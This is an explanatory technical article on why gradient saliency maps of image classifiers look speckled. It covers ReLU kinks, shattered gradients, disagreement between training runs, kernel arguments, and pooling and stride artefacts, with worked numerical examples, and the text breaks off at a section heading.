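# Why Gradient Saliency Maps Are Speckled, and How Smoothing Priors Change Them

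## What a gradient map shows, and two meanings of smoothness

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly an image classifier's output would react to a small change in each pixel. Researchers use these maps to check what a neural network relies on when it labels a photograph, such as whether its score for "gazelle" depends on the animal or on the grass behind it. For ordinary networks the map is grainy. Bright dots are scattered over the animal and often over the grass, and adjacent pixels in the same patch of fur can have very different values. Researchers have proposed many ways to make the maps smoother, but they disagree about whether smoothing helps a viewer learn more about the classifier or only makes the map easier to look at.

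### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, 150,528 numbers in all. An image classifier is a function that takes this array, $x$, and returns a class score, or logit, $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$.

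Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The weights stay the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. Between convolutions sits a ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the whole stack as "a single differentiable score function" running from raw pixels to class scores. (Strictly, a ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, but real images almost never land there.)

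### From the score to the map

Since the score is differentiable, one can ask how fast it changes as a single pixel value changes. The derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, one for each pixel and colour channel, make up the raw gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large convolutional networks, and they motivated it with a linear classifier. If the score is $w^T x + b$, the size of each weight $w_i$ is a natural measure of how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

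$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i - x_{0,i}).$$

The derivatives serve as the weights. The formula does not determine how far from $x_0$ the approximation stays accurate.

Why the score and not the probability? Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\Big),$$

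so a pixel could look important for "gazelle" only because it lowers the score for "impala". Simonyan and colleagues met this problem when they generated artificial images to maximise a class, and they used the unnormalised score to keep the optimisation on the class in question. The convention has lasted: Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, also take the pre-softmax score as the quantity to explain.

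Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, using the same backpropagation as training. The pass starts at the class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer. At a convolution, it convolves the incoming gradient with the flipped kernel. At a ReLU, it keeps the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. None of these steps is random, so a second run on the same image gives the same dots, up to rounding. The literature commonly calls this speckle "noise", which is therefore a little misleading.

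A derivative measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In the linear classifier, pixel $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score, which is zero for a black pixel however large its weight. In a deep network, a feature can matter a great deal and still have a small derivative because the score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference image (often all black) to the real one and multiplying by the difference between the two. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then sums the weighted maps into a heatmap, which is usually coarse.

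### Turning derivatives into a picture

The backward pass produces three signed numbers at each pixel, one per colour channel, but a greyscale map has room for only one. The choice of how to combine them affects the map more than it might seem.

Saliency maps usually drop the gradient's sign. In *SmoothGrad*, which proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They suggested this may be because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". The sign carries information on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white.

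Each pixel has a derivative for each of its three colour channels, and these have to be combined to show one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, a public code collection from the Google research group behind SmoothGrad, sums the absolute values, and it also has a signed display that sums the derivatives with their signs kept. For a pixel with derivatives 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the largest magnitude is 0.5, the sum of absolute values is 1.0, and the signed sum is 0.2. The same pixel can therefore be bright in one display and nearly neutral in another.

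A few pixels have gradients far above the rest, and if the largest one sets the top of the grey scale, almost every other pixel looks black. Smilkov and colleagues found that capping the values at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this. On a 224 by 224 map, that cap makes about 500 pixels equally white and spreads the grey scale over the other 49,700. This makes the picture readable, but it also makes dots with moderate gradients visible, so how speckled a map looks depends partly on where the cap is set.

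These habits persist. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a typical recent procedure for brain scans in which, before judging the maps, researchers take absolute values, blur with a Gaussian 4 mm wide at half its height (a blur width $s$ of about 1.7 mm), and scale to the 99th percentile.

### The speckle

Speckle means that neighbouring pixels have very different map values, and that these differences follow no visible structure in the image. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that some highlighted pixels look randomly selected to a human eye, and that the match with regions a person would pick out is "rough at best".

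Gradient maps are rough, but they do contain information about where an object is. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the ImageNet contest, with a network trained only on image labels and not on marked positions. They took pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as seeds for the object and pixels below the 30th as seeds for the background, then used colour-based segmentation to fill in the rest. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The segmentation contributed to this result, and each map they displayed was already an average over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. Still, scattered dots unrelated to the object could hardly have supplied usable seeds.

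More recent networks also produce speckled maps. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) computed the "expected frequency" of a map, which is the average rate at which its values alternate across the image, weighted by the strength of each rate. They used pixel ranks so that a few extreme gradients could not dominate. The raw gradient maps of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, averaged 0.263. Those of a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another, averaged 0.222, about a sixth lower. A plain convolutional network with ReLUs reached 0.390, but on a smaller dataset, so that figure is only loosely comparable.

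### Two things called high frequency

Researchers often explain speckle by saying that networks depend on "high frequencies", a phrase with two meanings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) begin *Frequency Principle* by separating them. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, criticize the field for confusing them.

Spatial frequency, $k$, is how fast values alternate across the pixels of a picture or map. A uniform grey image contains only $k = 0$. A pattern that flips at every pixel has $k = 1/2$ cycle per pixel, the fastest alternation a pixel grid can hold. A low-pass filter keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation. Blurring is a familiar example.

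Input-space frequency is a property of the classifier as a function, where each image is one point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. If the class score or its gradient changes a lot when that point moves slightly, the function has high input-space frequencies. Xu and colleagues connect this with adversarial examples, which are images that a small alteration pushes into the wrong class. Spatial frequency is easy to measure on a map, but nobody can compute the full input-space spectrum of a real network because the number of frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

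A classifier for four pixels in a row shows how far apart the two can be. Let its score be

$$S(x) = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4.$$

The gradient is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ for every image, so it is perfectly smooth as a function of the input. The map is still as rough as possible across the pixels, because it flips sign at every step and all of its variation is at the highest frequency, $k = 1/2$. Averaging the gradients of a thousand noisy copies of the image would return exactly $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ again, while a small blur with weights $(1/4, 1/2, 1/4)$ would turn the two middle values into zero.

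For the opposite case, let the score be $\sin\big(100\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)\big)$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. All four derivatives are always equal, so the map is flat. But brightening every pixel by just under 0.008, about two steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, reverses the sign of the whole gradient. Blurring across pixels leaves this map unchanged, while averaging over noisy copies of the image shrinks it towards zero.

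Taking absolute values turns the first example's weights, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so the fastest possible alternation appears as an even grey. Weights of $(2, 0, 2, 0)$ would keep their stripes. The order of the steps also matters. The middle of the map is zero if the blur comes first, but one if the absolute values are taken first, as in the brain-scan recipe.

Xu and colleagues found that networks often fit the low frequencies of a function before the high ones. This result concerns frequency in input space, so it does not imply that gradient maps will be spatially smooth. He and colleagues point out that which spatial frequencies a network learns first depends on the dataset, although low ones usually dominate in natural images.

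The two kinds of smoothness may still be linked in trained networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as pixels in photographs are, a trained network with more high-frequency content in input space also has more in its gradient map across the pixels. The theorem covers only the high end of each spectrum. The proof uses one training sample, one explained sample, and a linear approximation around one sharp change. It also relies on a theory of networks as kernel methods, which Mehrpanah and colleagues say to treat with caution. The four-pixel classifier is not a counterexample, because its weights did not come from training on photographs, but it does show that the link does not follow from the definitions alone.

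### A true account or an artefact?

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues left two explanations open for the speckle. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply from one image to the next that its value at any single image means little.

For the classifier $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, the stripes in the gradient map accurately show how the score depends on each pixel. Raising the odd pixels by 0.1 and lowering the even ones by 0.1 increases the score by 0.4, while brightening all four equally leaves it unchanged. Someone who blurred the stripes away would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores its input. The sine classifier's derivative is also exact, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any change larger than a couple of grey levels. Whether a trained network resembles the first classifier, the second, or some of each is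 an empirical question.

The question remains. Mehrpanah and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and treat speckle as a sign that the network depends on high-frequency information. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, apply SmoothGrad to their maps to reduce noise and make them "more visually appealing". Visual appeal concerns the viewer, so it would be a reason to smooth under either explanation. Birchfield's 2026 lecture notes, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, follow their sections on saliency maps and Grad-CAM with one headed "Do these maps actually track what the model uses?"

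Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier relied on. The insertion and deletion scores are common tests of it, though researchers dispute how far to trust them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both in *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and plots the class probability as it falls. The score is the area under that curve, and a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. Both scores range from 0 to 1 (*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, 2023).

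Suppose an image has four pixels, the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and a map ranks the pixels. The probabilities might run like this:

| Pixels removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.30 and an insertion score of 0.70. A map that ranked the same pixels in reverse order would score 0.70 for deletion and 0.30 for insertion.

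This mirror image depends on using the same filler for missing pixels in both tests, and Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred picture, because a classifier may mistake an oval region on a blank canvas for a balloon. With either filler, only the map's ranking of the pixels affects the scores. Brightening a whole map therefore changes neither score, while blurring it can change the ranking. Taking absolute values of the striped four-pixel map leaves all its pixels tied, so these tests have no ranking to use.

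## Why the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images

Differentiation magnifies fast variation, including variation too small to notice in the function itself. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x).$$

The graph of $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ is a slightly rippled line that stays within 0.1 of the straight line $y = x$. The derivative of $f$, $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, ranges from −9 to 11. The slope is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 at $x = 0.031$, although $f$ rises by 0.031 between those points, just as the straight line does. The derivative is negative at about 47% of points, so someone who measured the slope at one random point would have almost an even chance of concluding that $f$ falls as $x$ grows.

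Differentiating a ripple multiplies its height by its frequency, so $a\sin(\omega x)$ becomes $a\omega\cos(\omega x)$. The ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ is a hundred times lower than $0.1\sin(100x)$, but both derivatives swing between −10 and 10. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the gradient more generally as a high-pass filter, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones. Frequency here means how rapidly the score oscillates as the input changes, not how fine the detail is within an image. A class score with small, fast ripples can therefore change gently from one image to the next while its gradient changes erratically. The kinks in a ReLU network have much the same effect, because the gradient can jump at each kink.

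### Kinks and linear regions

For a given image, each ReLU in a network is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so the class score is a linear function of the image and its gradient is constant. The space of images therefore splits into regions, one for each pattern of on and off ReLUs. The score is continuous at the border between two regions, but the gradient jumps.

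A network with two pixels and one ReLU is enough to show this:

$$S(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 4\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

At $x = (0.500, 0.501)$ the ReLU is off and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Raising the first pixel by 0.002, about half a grey level, switches the ReLU on, and the gradient becomes $(5, -3)$. The score barely changes, from 1.001 to 1.007, but the saliency map goes from uniform to having opposite signs at neighbouring pixels.

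When a ReLU with input $z_j$ switches on, the gradient gains $w_j \nabla z_j$, where $w_j$ is the derivative of the score with respect to that ReLU's output. Here the added term is $4 \times (1, -1)$. The second derivative, the usual measure of how fast a gradient changes, is zero inside every region of such a network, so *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the size of the jump between adjacent regions instead.

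Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, showed how to compute exactly a radius around an image within which the gradient cannot change. The distance from the image to the border of ReLU $j$ is $|z_j| / \lVert\nabla z_j\rVert$, and the radius is the smallest of these distances over all the ReLUs. In the two-pixel network it is $0.001/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.0007. The distance to the nearest change in gradient can be larger, since two adjacent regions occasionally share the same gradient. Lee and colleagues also distinguish unstable gradients from adversarial examples. A gradient can be very large, which makes the classifier easy to fool, and still be the same at every nearby image.

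Real networks have many borders. When ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, receives a 224 by 224 photograph, its first layer applies 64 kernels at 112 by 112 positions, so that layer alone has 802,816 ReLUs.

Smilkov and colleagues plotted the effect in 2017. They added one sample of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. Along the way they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. All three derivatives changed substantially, even though the two ends of the path look identical to a person and the network classified every image along it correctly. The plot shows the derivatives as fractions of the largest derivative in the whole map, so the changes are large relative to the whole map and not just to that pixel's own values.

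The path between two nearly identical images is not especially short in the space of images. Inception v3, the network in their photograph experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, changing all of them by about 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 5. Changing one colour channel of one pixel from zero to its maximum moves it only 1. A change too small to see can therefore cross many borders.

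The plot covers one pixel of one image in one direction, so it only modestly supports the conjecture that such fluctuations cause the speckle. In 2025 Bacha and George explained ReLU gradients the same way, but they were still unsure whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from limitations of the method.

### Depth and shattered gradients

A single kink changes the gradient by one term, but in a deep network the effects of many kinks compound, and the gradients at two different inputs can be almost unrelated. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how quickly gradients at different inputs become less similar as depth increases.

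"The Shattered Gradients Problem" begins with networks that map one number to one number, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights. It computes the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the output weights of the ReLUs that are on. As the input changes, ReLUs switch on or off one at a time, so the derivative follows a random walk and stays similar at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, the derivative resembles white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

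The explanation comes from counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all the routes from the input to the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every ReLU on the route is on. When the weights are random with mean zero, different routes are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that the same routes are open for both. Suppose that each layer has $N$ ReLUs, that half of them are on for each input, and that a quarter are on for both, as would happen if coin flips decided. Over $L$ layers, each input has $(N/2)^L$ open routes and the two share $(N/4)^L$. The correlation between their gradients is the ratio,

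$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

Residual networks, such as ResNet18 and ResNet50, add each layer's input to its output through a skip connection. Routes can now bypass a layer, and a bypass is open for every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1 + 1$ and the covariance by $1 + \tfrac12$, so the correlation falls by a factor of $3/4$ per layer instead of $1/2$. That is still exponential decay. Two further ingredients slow it down much more: batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, and a factor $r$ that shrinks each layer's contribution before the network adds it to the skip connection. With both, the correlation falls roughly as $1/(r\sqrt{L})$ in very deep networks. The formulas of Balduzzi and colleagues give these values:

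| Untrained network | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | below $10^{-30}$ |
| Skip connections only | 0.06 | below $10^{-12}$ |
| Skip connections, batch normalization, $r = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Skip connections, batch normalization, $r = 0.1$ | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Balduzzi and colleagues derived the theory for fully connected networks but found the same ordering in convolutional ones. They computed the gradients of untrained networks with 2 to 50 layers on batches of 256 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. As depth increased, the gradients approached white noise much faster in plain networks than in residual ones.

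The formulas describe typical pairs of inputs, which share half of their active ReLUs in each layer. Two nearly identical photographs share far more, but the same path count gives a rough estimate for them. If a share $q$ of the ReLUs active for one image are also active for the other in each layer, the correlation in a plain network with $L$ layers is about $q^L$. With 50 layers, the correlation is 0.61 for $q = 0.99$ and 0.005 for $q = 0.9$, so switching even a small share of the ReLUs in each layer can lower it substantially.

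These results also apply only to networks at initialization, whereas saliency maps are usually made for trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not analyse it.

Later work suggests that the number of linear regions can both fall and rise during training. In untrained networks, the number of regions along a straight line tends to grow in proportion to the number of ReLUs, according to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found that an upper bound on the number of regions around individual data points fell in the first several of 20 passes through the training data, then rose. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) looked at much longer training and reproduced an earlier finding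 that the number of regions near the data drops sharply at the end. Fewer borders between regions do not guarantee a steadier gradient, because the jumps at the remaining borders could be larger.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Retraining a network is another way to test how much of its saliency map is accidental. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128 by 128 pixels. All 30 networks had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

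For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the 30 raw gradient maps, their mean $\mu_i$ at each pixel and their standard deviation $d_i$. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}.$$

The ratio of the part the maps had in common to the part that varied between networks averaged about 0.59, so the varying part was about 70% larger. Measured by squared size, only about a quarter of a typical map was common to the 30 networks. The maps differed in the broad areas they highlighted as well as in their fine grain. For one photograph of a golf ball, the areas highlighted for different networks hardly overlapped, although Woerl and colleagues chose their illustrations to show large differences.

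The starting weights and the optimization both contribute to the variation. In a separate comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so a good deal of the variation still came from the optimization. A slower, more conventional training method gave a ratio of 0.79, so the fast schedule in the main experiment did not cause the variation.

To study architecture, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many designs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Adding layers, from one to four, lowered the ratio. Adding filters, from 4 to 128 per layer, raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as expected if many parallel routes average out. Making the networks nonlinear caused the largest drop, whether with ReLUs or with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring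 values.

That drop fits the explanation based on kinks, but another result from Woerl and colleagues fits it less well. They also trained VGG19, an older convolutional network, on Imagenette with softplus, a smooth function that resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. The ratio was 0.585, and they reported no qualitative difference from ReLU, so networks can disagree even without sharp corners. They suggest that the networks may settle into different solutions, or that nonlinear layers amplify small numerical differences.

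Averaging the maps removes much of the variation. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 30 networks raises it about 5.5 times, from 0.59 to about 3.2, and averaging over 50 raises it about 7 times. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the averaged map is the exact raw gradient map of a combined classifier whose class score is the mean of the 30 networks' scores. It is useful for learning which features of the photographs predict the class. It is less useful for checking one network before deploying it, because averaging removes the features peculiar to that network.

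The ratio measures disagreement between networks, not speckle. Even perfectly smooth maps would have a low ratio if each network highlighted a different part of the dog. Each map is still the correct derivative of its own network when the ratio is low.

Later studies have found the same kind of variation. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared two ResNet50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The two networks' maps became more alike when averaged over noisy copies of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (December 2025) treated variation between training runs as a known property of attribution maps. But its statistics, which compare the importance of whole image regions across models, stayed stable when the random seed changed.

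### From jumps between images to differences between pixels

The sine classifier showed that a gradient can jump from one image to the next without being speckled at any single image. Whether the gradient is speckled depends on how the jump is spread over the pixels. In the two-pixel network, the jump was $(4, -4)$ because the ReLU acts on the difference between the two pixels.

Mehrpanah and colleagues try to close this gap with a theorem that links high input-space frequencies to high spatial ones when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. They replace the network with a kernel method, which scores a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The kernel $K$ is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. Very wide networks behave approximately like kernel methods, and for ReLU networks the kernel resembles the Laplace kernel, $K = e^{-|u|}$,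 where $u$ is the difference between the inputs. It has a sharp peak at $u = 0$, where its slope flips from $+1$ to $-1$. The smooth alternative is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-u^2}$, which has a rounded peak.

Now take one row of pixels that brightens gradually in the image under study, and compare it with a training image that is an even 0.48 along the same row. The proof evaluates the kernel separately at each position, which gives these derivatives:

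| Pixel value | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference $u$ | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Derivative, Laplace kernel | 0.92 | 0.97 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Derivative, Gaussian kernel | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

Between the second and third pixels, the image goes from darker than the training image to brighter. The Laplace derivative jumps by 1.95 there, while the Gaussian derivative changes by 0.10. A kink in input space thus produces an abrupt difference in the derivative between two neighbouring pixels.

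This holds for the whole spectrum because we assume that neighbouring pixels are correlated. If both images vary gradually, their difference is close to a straight line near where it crosses zero. Along the row, $u$ then moves steadily across the kernel's peak, so the spatial spectrum of the map is a stretched copy of the spectrum of the kernel's derivative. For the Laplace kernel, the power at spatial frequency $k$ falls only as $1/k^2$, as it does for any sudden step, while for the Gaussian kernel it falls much faster. If neighbouring pixels were unrelated, the difference would jump back and forth across zero, and even the smooth kernel could produce a rough map.

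Several steps in this argument are unproven. The theorem requires the features that a network learns to be as spatially correlated as the photographs it learns from. Mehrpanah and colleagues find this intuitive but note that nobody has proved it. They also acknowledge that the assumption excludes sharp changes within the image, such as object edges, which classifiers may well depend on. Finally, they treat the image as continuous and don't work out what happens on a pixel grid.

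Evaluating the kernel separately at each position is a further gap. A Laplace kernel usually depends on the Euclidean distance between two whole images, $\lVert x - x'\rVert$. Its derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is then

$$-\frac{x_i - x'_i}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}\, e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert},$$

which passes smoothly through zero when a single pixel crosses the training value. The abrupt flip in the table disappears unless the two images are nearly identical everywhere. The theorem therefore describes a plausible mechanism for speckle more than it establishes one, and the case for the link rests mainly on experiment.

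### Softening the ReLU by degrees

To measure how rough a map is, Mehrpanah and colleagues again use the expected frequency. For a map of pixel ranks with spatial power spectrum $P(k)$, averaged over all directions, the formula is

$$\text{EF} = \frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}.$$

A row of four pixels with values $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ has an expected frequency of 1/4, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has 1/2. The published values include a scale factor, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

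Mehrpanah and colleagues then trained convolutional networks that were identical except for the sharpness of the ReLU. They replaced it with softplus,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the corner, and in the limit softplus becomes the ReLU. At $\beta = 0.9$ the slope takes about 4.9 units of $z$ to climb from 0.1 to 0.9, and at $\beta = 10$ it takes about 0.44. The networks had no skip connections or batch normalization, so that these could not confuse the result, though softening the ReLU leaves other sources of fine pattern, such as pooling and strides, in place.

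The maps became rougher as the corner became sharper. On Imagenette, the expected frequency of the raw gradient maps almost doubled, from 0.202 with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$ to 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs. The trend also appeared, on average, in four settings with ten training runs each (Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two resolutions). The effect looks smaller there, though. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' plot for full-size Imagenette, the values rise from roughly 3.25 to 4.25, or about 30%. These results give good support for the direction of the effect but leave its size uncertain.

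These networks were also weak classifiers. To compare them at equal accuracy, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached 60% on Imagenette's ten classes, well below the 87% or more that Woerl's networks achieved. When they removed the cap and trained for about 200 passes through the data, networks with sharper corners still tended to have rougher maps, but the pattern was less clear. The softest networks also ended with lower accuracy. Some of the fine detail that softening removes may therefore have helped classification, which would be a reason not to dismiss all speckle as meaningless.

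The result is compatible with the softplus test of Woerl and colleagues, because softening the ReLU can make each network's map less grainy without making different networks' maps highlight the same things.

Other design choices had effects that the theory of untrained networks would not predict. Depth made little difference to the spatial spectrum of trained networks, although greater depth shatters gradients at initialization. Skip connections, which protect against shattering, slightly increased the fine detail in the maps, and batch normalization increased it a lot. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the conflict over skip connections for future research. Shattering concerns the similarity of gradients at different images, so it may be a poor predictor of the differences between pixels in one map.

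The main result did not hold for vision transformers. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same transformer on Imagenette with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth alternative, the ReLU version had slightly smoother maps (0.239 against 0.248). They suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kernel from the one in their proof.

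## How pooling, strides, patches and ReLU gates add fine patterns

Some of the speckle comes from the network layers that shrink an image. In the backward pass, these layers divide the gradient unevenly between neighbouring pixels, and much of this unevenness exists before training.

### Pooling

A pooling layer replaces each small block of values with one number, which is the largest value in max-pooling and the mean in average-pooling. Suppose a network pools a 4 by 4 image in 2 by 2 blocks and its class score is the average of the four results. Each pooled value then has a derivative of 1/4. Max-pooling passes the whole 1/4 back to the largest pixel in the block, because a slight change to any of the other three would leave the maximum where it was. Average-pooling splits the 1/4 equally, so every pixel gets 1/16. For example:

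$$\text{image: }\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.9&0.4&0.3\\0.1&0.3&0.8&0.2\\0.5&0.6&0.1&0.7\\0.4&0.2&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{max-pooling gradient: }\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac14&0&0\\0&0&\tfrac14&0\\0&\tfrac14&0&\tfrac14\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average-pooling map would be 1/16 everywhere. Both maps add up to 1, so they give the same change in output when the whole image gets slightly brighter, and they differ only in the finer pattern.

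The dots in the max-pooling map have no regular spacing, because the largest pixel can be anywhere in its block. A small change in pixel values can also move them. In the lower left block, darkening the 0.6 pixel by 0.11 makes its neighbour the largest and moves the dot one pixel to the left. In a real network, pooling usually acts on feature maps rather than pixels, so the convolutions below it spread each dot over a small area before the gradient reaches the image.

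### Strides

Many networks shrink the image with a strided convolution instead, which moves its kernel more than one pixel at a time. With a kernel three pixels wide and a stride of 2, consecutive positions overlap by one pixel. If all the weights are 1 and every output has a derivative of 1, a pixel's gradient is the number of kernel positions that cover it. Away from the edges, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2, which is a constant 1.5 plus an alternation of ±0.5 at $k = 1/2$. In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much gradient as others.

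*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) analysed checkerboard patterns in networks that generate images. Such networks often enlarge a small array with a transposed convolution, in which each value adds to a patch of the larger array. The patches overlap unevenly whenever the kernel width is not divisible by the stride. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution is itself a transposed convolution, so the same checkerboard appears in classifiers' gradients. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) reports that the pattern also affects weight updates.

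Stacked layers produce coarser patterns too. Two of these equal-weight convolutions in a row give 3, 1, 3, 2, which repeats every four pixels.

The gradient can still be uneven when the kernel width is divisible by the stride, because it also depends on the weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 kernel with a stride of 2, three weights of 1 and one of −1. It covers each pixel once, yet one pixel in every four gets a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1. Odena and colleagues found that image generators with even overlap often learned kernels of this kind.

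The extreme case is a 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2. It reads only a quarter of the positions, on a fixed grid, so the other three quarters get no gradient from it. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. These layers usually sit on a skip connection beside a wider convolution, which supplies some gradient to the remaining positions.

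Odena and colleagues also saw the effect of strides in 2016, when they trained image generators against a second network that judged whether a picture was real. The generated pictures showed a strong pattern repeating every two pixels when the judging network had a stride of 2 in its first layer, but only a very mild one when that layer was ordinary. The team noticed a second, less regular fine pattern in pictures made by DeepDream, which alters an image by following a network's gradient, and guessed that max-pooling caused it.

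A checkerboard is easy to cancel because its position is fixed. Averaging the pattern 1, 2, 1, 2 with a copy shifted by one pixel gives 1.5 everywhere. DeepDream does something similar when it moves the image to a different offset at each step. In the backward pass, Herdt and colleagues averaged four copies of the gradient at every strided convolution except the first, with the copies shifted by zero or one pixel down and across.

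### Swapping the pooling layers

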